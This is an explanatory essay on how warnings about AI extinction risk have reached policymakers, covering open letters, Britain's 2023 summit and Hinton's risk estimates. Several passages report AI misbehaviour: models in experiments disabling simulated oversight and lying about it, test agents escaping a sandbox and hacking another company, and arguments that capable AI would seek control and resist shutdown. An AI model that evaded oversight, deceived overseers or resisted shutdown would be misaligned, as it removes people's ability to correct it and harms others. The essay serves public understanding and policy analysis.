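# Public warnings about AI extinction risk and what policymakers learn from them

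## What the warnings claim and how they could reach policy

Since 2023 prominent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public and governments that advanced AI could end humanity. The best known include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics at the University of Toronto, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts that in May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have since held summits, set up AI safety institutes and passed some laws, but it is much less clear how much the warnings influenced them.

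Alan Turing wrote in 1951, long before today's AI systems existed, that people should at some stage expect thinking machines to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen quickly. He reasoned that a machine better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human work.

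Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes disasters that humanity survives but cannot recover from, such as a permanent dictatorship. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published values range from below 0.01% to above 99%, and they often refer to different outcomes and time periods.

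### The claim in its main forms

People who warn about extinction do not all have the same event in mind, but the most common is probably loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written for governments, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, the systems would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do, carrying out long plans and evading shutdown, and a tendency to use that ability. Someone would also have to deploy them where they could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid.

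A machine could develop such a tendency without anyone intending it, because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. They train the system on examples and feedback, and it may learn something other than what they meant. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same spot during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment. It is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system whose goal differed slightly from the intended one might resist people's attempts to correct it.

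*Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, identifies ten speakers who argued that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves would escape human control. Nine argued that capabilities grow faster than safety work and public understanding, so superhuman AI could arrive before adequate safeguards are in place.

A person who wants to do harm could misuse an AI system even if the system is not misaligned. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat engineered pandemics as the gravest case. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. An attacker needs more than knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still limit attackers. Several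 AI companies nonetheless added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

A race between developers is dangerous mainly because it makes the other ways people could die more likely. Companies and states that fear falling behind may deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, even though, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, this is "in no one's best interest". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. Winning would not end the danger, because someone could misuse the AGI, immediately or years later, even if it does exactly what its owner asks.

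These differences matter for policy because the remedies differ. To counter misuse, Hendrycks and colleagues propose better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. To counter a race, they propose safety regulation and international coordination. A legislator who has heard only that "AI could kill us all" does not know which of these measures to vote for. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) listed large-scale social harms, malicious uses and irreversible loss of control together, and acknowledged that researchers lack consensus about how exactly such risks arise.

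### The main doubts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the researchers who reject this view of AI entirely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around it. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay in control throughout, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". If they are right, drastic measures against it would do harm.

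Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the economy and weaker for dangers that arise before a product reaches any customer. They say they see risk as coming mainly from deployment. But slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented a series of incidents between May and July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents had done it.

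Another reason for doubt, argued by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is that superintelligent machines will have no desire for self-preservation unless somebody programs it in. Laboratory results are some evidence against this. In one set of experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But the instruction partly explains that behavior, and Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, so they did not consider the later OpenAI incidents. Those incidents were far from irreversible, but they make the earlier judgment seem out of date.

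In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill every human being. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear war did not refute it, because detonating all 12,000 or so warheads would still leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves, and a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable.

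Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that this puts the difficulty in the wrong place. It argues that once people have permanently lost control, an AI has no need to hurry, and any population it governs is at its mercy. That seems a fair objection to treating the killing as the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that people can permanently lose control, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

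### Who gives the warnings, and by what routes

Officials hear confident people contradict each other about something that has never happened. Bengio and colleagues call the officials' predicament the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

It matters who gives the warning. Independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio have strong reputations and no commercial AI product to defend. Company heads know more about unreleased systems, but listeners can interpret their motives either way, because warning of an enormous danger implies that their product is enormously powerful but also invites regulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in its share prospectus of September 2026 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker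 evidence of conviction than it sounds, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus. Employees see the work from inside, and some resign in order to speak, as Jacob Coxon of Anthropic did the same month. Campaign groups have staff who can visit offices and help draft bills. The categories overlap. Hendrycks, for example, is both a researcher and the head of an advocacy organisation.

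Warnings can reach policymakers directly, through testimony, private briefings or reports written for governments. They can also reach them through the press and the public. Newspapers and broadcasters have some influence on an issue's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues, and politicians watch what voters care about. These routes often overlap, since journalists report on testimony and officials read the news.

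### How far a warning can get

We can break "influence" into five steps. Suppose a state senator attends a breakfast where a researcher describes extinction risk.

1. Exposure: the warning reaches her, which happened at the breakfast.
2. Belief: she comes to think the danger is real, or likelier than she had supposed.
3. Public position: she says so on the record, in a speech or by signing a letter.
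4. Formal act: an institution does something, such as hold a hearing or create a new body. Lund introduces a bill that would make developers test their largest models before release.
5. Policy in force: the legislature passes the bill, the governor signs it and an agency begins to enforce it.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A campaign could brief a thousand legislators and get no bill. People also skip steps. One of Lund's colleagues might vote for her bill in exchange for her vote on farm subsidies, without considering the risk of extinction.

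Whether belief in a warning leads to law depends on much besides the warning. The political scientist John Kingdon developed a well-known account of how issues get onto the agenda of the US federal government. He described three streams that run mostly independently of each other. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that needs action. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often before anyone has a use for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds power. A big change in the agenda becomes possible when the three meet, during what Kingdon called a policy window, which closes quickly. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who spend their own time, money or reputation on joining a problem to a proposal while the window is open.

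An extinction warning mainly supplies the problem. If nobody has a workable bill ready when Lund's colleagues start to worry, they may well have moved on by the time somebody writes one. On Kingdon's account, the same warning can fail one year and succeed the next. A bill drafted for another purpose, such as reporting cyberattacks, might also pass because of the alarm. A weakness of the model is that a window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than before.

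### The missing comparison

Suppose Lund's bill becomes law. We could say that the breakfast caused it only if we knew what she would have done without the breakfast, and nobody can observe that. Every claim about the influence of warnings has this basic difficulty, and several features of AI policy make it worse.

The effect of warnings on policy is hard to separate from that of other events. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, the same month as an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI training and two months before the Statement on AI Risk. A minister who took up AI safety that summer could have been responding to the letter, the statement or their own experience of using the model. New models also prompt researchers to speak out, so warnings and policy activity could increase together even if neither affected the other. Accidents, lobbying by companies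 and changes of government can also influence policy.

Testimony may also come before a bill without having caused it, because a committee chair who has already decided to legislate may invite witnesses who will support the decision. The people involved have an interest in how the decision is explained, since campaigners have reason to claim credit and a politician would probably rather cite a Nobel laureate than a donor. Some influence may go unrecorded, for example if a warning persuades officials to drop a plan to weaken existing rules.

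The available kinds of evidence get round this to different degrees:

- Documented cases show what happened in what order, and sometimes include an official's own account of what moved them. They cannot show what the official would have done otherwise.
- Campaign records count meetings held and statements signed. The campaign picks whom to approach and what to publish.
- Framing experiments give randomly chosen groups of people different messages and compare their answers. They can show that a message changed minds. But they usually measure opinion shortly after reading, among people who do not write laws.
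- Surveys of officials show what officials say they believe, with little on why.
- Field experiments with officials, in which researchers choose at random which real officials receive which message, come closest to supplying the missing comparison. The outcome is usually something small, such as a reply to an email, and a long way from a law.

Self-selection, the distortion that arises when people choose whether to take part in a study, can affect any of these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large it might be. Before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment of humanity at 40% to 60%. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Differences in wording, answer format and date probably explain some of the gap, as the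 paper acknowledges. Still, the response of an audience that starts at about 50% is a poor guide to how a legislature would respond to the same talk.

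## What the open letters said and what governments did next

Open letters are easier to study than most warnings because each has a fixed text and a date, so we can check what governments had already done when it came out. Four matter most. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In May Hendrycks released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, along with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) to explain it. The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) in October 2025, and employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026.

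| Letter | What the signatories asked for | Who signed | Does the text name extinction? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27,565 people by 5 May 2023, including Bengio and Elon Musk | No | No pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | That reducing extinction risk be a global priority | Hundreds of experts and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Yes | British and EU leaders quoted it |
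| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Almost 65,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon | Only in an accompanying paragraph | No ban in the United States |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | No | Some American legislators endorsed it or borrowed its wording |

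The pause letter is by far the most detailed. It called for a public, verifiable pause, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies could not quickly agree to pause. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, audits, legal liability, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption.

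Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter calling for a six-month pause on 29 March. The British government published its AI white paper the same day, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation" (ITPro, *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*), and companies continued to train larger models.

### Why one sentence could get signatures that a list could not

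On 30 May 2023, Hendrycks and his co-signatories declared that reducing the danger of AI-caused extinction "should be a global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Far fewer people signed this statement than the pause letter, but they included people who had refused to sign the earlier one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it after complaining that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates, who had said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, also signed. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google in public while he worked there.

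The simplest explanation is that each extra demand puts off some potential signatories. Suppose a letter contains ten demands and 90% of experts would accept each one. If their objections are independent, only about 35% would accept all ten (0.9^10). The real loss is smaller, because people do sign letters they partly disagree with. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories of its letter agreed with it "a hundred percent". But a chief executive is less likely to overlook a clause that would stop work at his own company.

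David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence for this reason. The organisers wrote in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might overcome this. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without being dismissed as cranks. Hendrycks's group also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Future of Life Institute had not managed this in March, when its letter leaked early and someone maliciously added false names.

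Brevity does not seem to be the whole explanation. The Statement on Superintelligence is only thirty words long, and more than 700 people had signed it on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). By the time the total neared 65,000, the Future of Life Institute listed eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. The organisers had asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they described in the accompanying paragraph as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. The three men could sign the 2023 sentence mainly because it required nothing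 of them.

The 2023 statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction might happen, and it doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some signatories may not even have agreed that the statement was about extinction. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed it and then wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a serious risk of roughly the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war.

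### The employees' letter and its ambiguity

*Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down, arguing that no company or country could risk doing so alone.

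This wording probably made the list of signatories possible. They included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identified three choices that helped. The organisers separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used the new word "pacing" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the existential threats, so people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

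Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. He accused the signatories of "softpedaling" and objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks". He argued that a reader might take it to mean AI agents that hack other companies, while some signatories meant machines that would replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the organisers were right to leave it so. He is probably correct if the purpose was to get signatures, but Soares has the stronger argument if it was to tell officials what the signatories feared.

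Most employees did not sign, even though the letter was softly worded. Mowshowitz reproduces a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on the first day, 267 of 1,134 signatories had withheld their names. Many of the other employees may never have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs, so we can't infer that they disagreed with it.

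Journalists filled in some of what the organisers left vague. Gold (2026) began CNN's report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by writing that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote that they were not currently asking any company to slow down. She quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". An official who read only the CNN headline would have wrongly believed that the staff were demanding a slowdown.

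Politicians also used the letter for their own purposes. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it a week after it appeared. His press release, *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", which the employees had not requested. He cited the recent hacking incidents before the letter in his explanation, so they may have influenced him more than the signatures did. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) wrote directly to the companies, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The phrase had passed from the employees to legislators in under six weeks, which shows that these legislators had encountered the employees' language and taken a public position.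 But they had already passed safety laws, so they needed little persuading.

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary accord, which companies signed at the White House in September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of controls, which cover monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. None of them is a tool for slowing development across the industry.

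### Britain in 2023, date by date

Britain is the best case for the view that the Statement on AI Risk changed policy. Within six months of it, the government had held the first global summit on AI safety and founded a state institute to test AI models. The order of events makes the case look weaker:

- 13 March 2023: in a review of security and foreign policy, the government promises a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT.
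- 29 March: it publishes the white paper that promises a light touch. The pause letter reaches the newspapers the same day.
- 24 April: it gives the taskforce an initial £100 million.
- 24 May: Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.
- 30 May: Hendrycks's organisation publishes the Statement on AI Risk.
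- 7 June: the government announces that Britain will host a global summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- 18 June: it names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce.
- 26 October: Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute.
- 1 and 2 November: governments meet at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War, and issue the Bletchley Declaration.

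The statement cannot have caused the taskforce, its £100 million or the meeting in Downing Street, because all three came first. Sunak also already knew of the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, since his office had mentioned it six days earlier. The pause letter could have influenced the funding and the meeting, but it came too late to explain the original promise of a taskforce. The three executives who met Sunak on 24 May also signed the statement on the 30th, so he had heard from some of the signatories in private before the public warning appeared.

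The statement's influence on the summit is harder to judge. Sunak responded to the statement by saying that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and the government announced the summit eight days after the statement, which is very little time to conceive an international summit and get other governments interested. Sunak was also visiting President Biden in Washington that week and wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI. Officials had probably discussed a summit earlier, although the statement may have made it easier to devote the event to safety.

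The warnings are more likely to have influenced the change in the taskforce's purpose. In April ministers presented it largely as a way for Britain to build and adopt foundation models. By the autumn it was recruiting researchers to look for dangerous capabilities, and it then became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth, who led this change, had signed the pause letter and published an essay in the Financial Times in April that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The warnings reached policy through his appointment, which gave somebody who was already making them a government job and a budget. But Sunak's government chose him, so it must have been fairly receptive already.

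Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because the systems do not do what people intend. They did not mention extinction or take on binding duties, but they supported work towards a shared scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report.

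Britain reached the fourth of the five steps of influence. It held a summit, signed a declaration and set up a new public institute, but no law required companies to let the institute examine their models, so access depended on their agreement.

### The leaders who quoted the sentence

Quotation is firmer evidence of influence than timing, because it shows at least that a warning reached the person quoting it. On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Statement on AI Risk in her annual address to the European Parliament. She then proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Sunak also quoted the statement on 26 October, in the speech where he announced the AI Safety Institute.

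Sunak quoted the statement but told his audience that this was not a risk to lose sleep over, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Von der Leyen also quoted it, but as Kayser-Bril (2026) points out in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, she moved on within seconds to praise the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Because the statement asked for no particular measure, politicians could quote it in a speech supporting any measure, or hardly any. If it had proposed a licensing scheme, Sunak could not have quoted it in full and then declined to legislate without obviously contradicting himself, and he might well have decided not to quote it at all.

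### What lasted in Britain

Sunak, whose government had created the institute, lost the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on national security risks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics complained that safety had become less of a priority, but the institute continued its work on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the risks closest to those in the 2023 warnings.

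Britain's Labour Party promised in its manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the intention in vaguer terms. No law has followed, and the government's September 2026 update on AI still listed no bill on frontier AI. British campaigners have since turned to persuading members of Parliament one at a time.

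A warning that produces a few months of intense attention is much more likely to lead to an institute than a law. An institute needs only a budget and a minister's decision, while a law needs parliamentary time and years of support, and it creates opponents with money. Nobody can say how much of the later failure to legislate came from the warnings being vague and how much from a change of government, American pressure or the British government's wish to attract investment.

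### Do extinction warnings serve the companies?

Many critics noticed at once that the people warning of extinction in May 2023 included the people building the technology. Some called the warning public relations, and others suspected that the companies wanted rules that only large firms could afford to follow. In 2026, according to Baker Botts, US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that would give them a "moat", or barrier against competitors.

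Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions, developed the charge in April 2026. Tobacco companies, he writes, fought regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak and that more research was needed. He says AI executives shift attention towards future catastrophes, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. They can then argue that only they know how to handle such a dangerous technology.

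As evidence, Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one, and that Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that same year. He adds that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but von der Leyen was speaking of extinction by September 2023. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives coordinated and thinks they more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

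The history is weaker than the argument about incentives. Policymakers' language changed between 2021 and 2023, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 also appeared in those years, which may also explain the change. Kayser-Bril attributes the sentence that von der Leyen quoted to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit organised the statement and they were two of its hundreds of signatories. The AI Act also became stricter at first, in the area where one would expect extinction warnings to have an effect. The 2024 law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not. The Commission proposed delaying and simplifying other parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

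A warning can be true even if it benefits the people who sign it, and defenders can also point out that commercial interest explains only some of the signatures. More than a hundred professors of AI signed the statement, and most had no frontier model to sell. Turing and Good described the danger decades before there was an industry to benefit. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He did not invent the worry to protect a product, though this doesn't prove that he was sincere in 2023.

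One can find a selfish motive for almost any position a company takes, so we cannot judge which warnings to believe by motive alone. No Meta leader signed in 2023, which is sometimes offered as evidence that extinction talk isn't simply good for AI companies. But Meta was then giving its models away for anyone to download and modify, and controls on dangerous models would have threatened that strategy. Musk may also have had a commercial motive for signing the pause letter, because a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

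Comparing the four letters gives the critics better evidence than Kayser-Bril uses. The heads of the three leading companies all signed the one letter that named extinction and made no specific demands. None signed the call for an immediate pause or the call for a ban. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, but the letter committed them only to helping design tools they might never have to use.

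How companies respond to a rule that would burden them is probably more informative. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Hendrycks's organisation had co-sponsored, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Its opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wanted regulation to keep out competitors, but it fits the idea that it preferred warnings to rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

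## Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings

An open letter can include only requests that its signatories will accept. Geoffrey Hinton has also issued his own warnings about AI since 2023, so we can follow how his estimates and proposals have changed.

Hinton, who was born in London in 1947, began working on neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns skills from data. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, the method developers still use to train them. In 2012 he and two students built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and he worked there until 2023.

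### Why he left Google

Hinton announced his departure from Google on 1 May 2023. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that he had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. A year later, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, Hinton gave a fuller account, saying that he had several reasons for leaving and that at 75 he had decided to retire anyway.

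Hinton had long thought that computer models were inferior to the brain, but in 2022, as companies trained much larger language models, he began to suspect that these models might learn in a better way. He also extrapolated from recent progress, telling Metz to take the difference between AI at the time and AI five years earlier and "propagate it forwards".

The advantage Hinton mentions most often is that copies of one network can share what they learn. Each copy can study different data, and the copies can then average the changes to their connections. People have to explain things to each other, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a model with a trillion connections can exchange trillions of bits. This is a real advantage in learning, though much of what the copies exchange may not be useful knowledge. It also doesn't show what they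 would do with that knowledge.

Hinton gave a second argument at a conference two days after Metz's article appeared. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he worried that people would let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal. For example, someone who wants to fly from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would probably seek it. It would also try to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish a task if it no longer exists.

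Other researchers had made this argument years earlier. It is fairly convincing about an ideal planner, but it is less clear how strongly it applies to trained systems. An agent that books flights might in principle benefit from more power but never have learned to seek it.

### Where "10 to 20 per cent" comes from

Hinton's best-known statement is that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He reached that estimate in stages, and he also changed his forecasts of when AI would match humans.

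| Occasion | Chance that AI wipes out humanity | Timeline | Basis he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS interview, March 2023 | "Not inconceivable"; he declined to give a number | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | People can avoid it if they are sensible, but politics requires everybody to be sensible |
| Question session at METR, which tests AI systems, June 2024 | Above 50% in his own view; 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's | None given with the estimate | His own judgement, adjusted for the opinions of everybody he knows |
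| BBC radio, December 2024 | 10% to 20% within 30 years | Most experts expect AI smarter than people, probably within 20 years | Humans have never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves |
| AI for Good, a UN summit, July 2025 | About 20% within 20 years | He feared superintelligence as early as 2029 | "Gut feelings" |
| Ai4, an industry conference, August 2025 | No new estimate | AGI in 5 to 20 years | Progress faster than he had expected |

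When the CBS interviewer asked for a number, Hinton first joked that it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023), a transcript that a forum user posted because news articles had left out the context, shows that he had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons. At that point he may have been more worried about bad people using AI than about AI acting against everyone.

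Hinton was most informative at the METR session, where he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50% but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Adjusting for other experts' views is reasonable, but anyone who uses the number needs to know that he has done it. Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50%, another expert's is 5%, and Hinton tells a legislator 15% to allow for such colleagues' doubts. If she averages his 15% with the other expert's 5%, she counts those doubts twice and gets 10%, although the average of the two people's own estimates is 27.5%.

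In December 2024 NDTV presented Hinton's estimate in the BBC interview as an increase from his earlier 10%. But he had given the same range six months before, and when the presenter asked whether his views had changed, he began with "Not really". When asked whether the odds had gone up, he did add "If anything", which is weak evidence of a change. A reader of the headline would have thought Hinton had learned something new.

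The time period also matters. If the danger were equal every year, 10% to 20% over 30 years would mean about 0.4% to 0.7% a year, while 20% over 20 years would mean about 1.1%. The July 2025 figure is therefore more alarming than the earlier range, but we shouldn't read much into the difference. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of the July conversation, the interviewer proposed 20% in 20 years. Hinton answered "More or less, yes" and said there was no really good way to estimate such numbers.

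A policymaker can learn from Hinton's estimate that a distinguished researcher is seriously worried, and that he doesn't think disaster is certain. But the estimate doesn't come from a model that others could check by changing an assumption and seeing how the result changes, so she can't use it to work out whether a particular law would reduce the risk from 15% to 14% or to 5%.

### From no solution to maternal instincts

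In Brown's account, Hinton said in May 2023 that he would have liked to offer "a nice, simple solution" but had none. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing. By December 2024 he was arguing that only government regulation could force large companies to do more safety research. The following spring he suggested that they spend about a third of their computing power on it.

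Hinton was more specific at AI for Good, where he said he wanted international research institutes to study how to train AI systems to be benevolent. He said the most powerful systems would have to be benevolent because humans would be unable to control malevolent ones trained by bad actors. He hoped the United States and China could cooperate on this, since neither wants AI to take over. He also said that companies that make chemicals or biological material to order should have to check that they aren't making something dangerous. A legislator could draft a bill from that last proposal, but the bill would address misuse and wouldn't help against a system that escaped control.

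A month later, at Ai4 in Las Vegas, he said that trying to keep AI submissive was "not going to work" because the systems would be much smarter than people. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he argued that developers should therefore give AI something like maternal instincts. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton did not know how to do this technically but thought researchers had to work on it.

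Fei-Fei Li, another AI pioneer and an old friend of Hinton's, told Egan that this was the wrong way to frame the matter and that no human should have to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, favoured cooperative relationships between people and AI over trying to instil human values in AI.

Hinton is probably right that people can't count on dominating something far more intelligent than they are, but his alternative mostly restates the problem. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and developers don't know how to train a system to care reliably about people and keep caring as it grows more capable. Li's objection seems a good one even if the technical work succeeds, because mothers constantly overrule their babies, and people in the care of such a system might likewise be safe but have little say in their own future.

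By October 2025 Hinton had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, although he had earlier described halting AI development as naive. He may have changed his mind about what is politically possible, or decided that a ban was worth asking for anyway.

### The dispute with Yann LeCun

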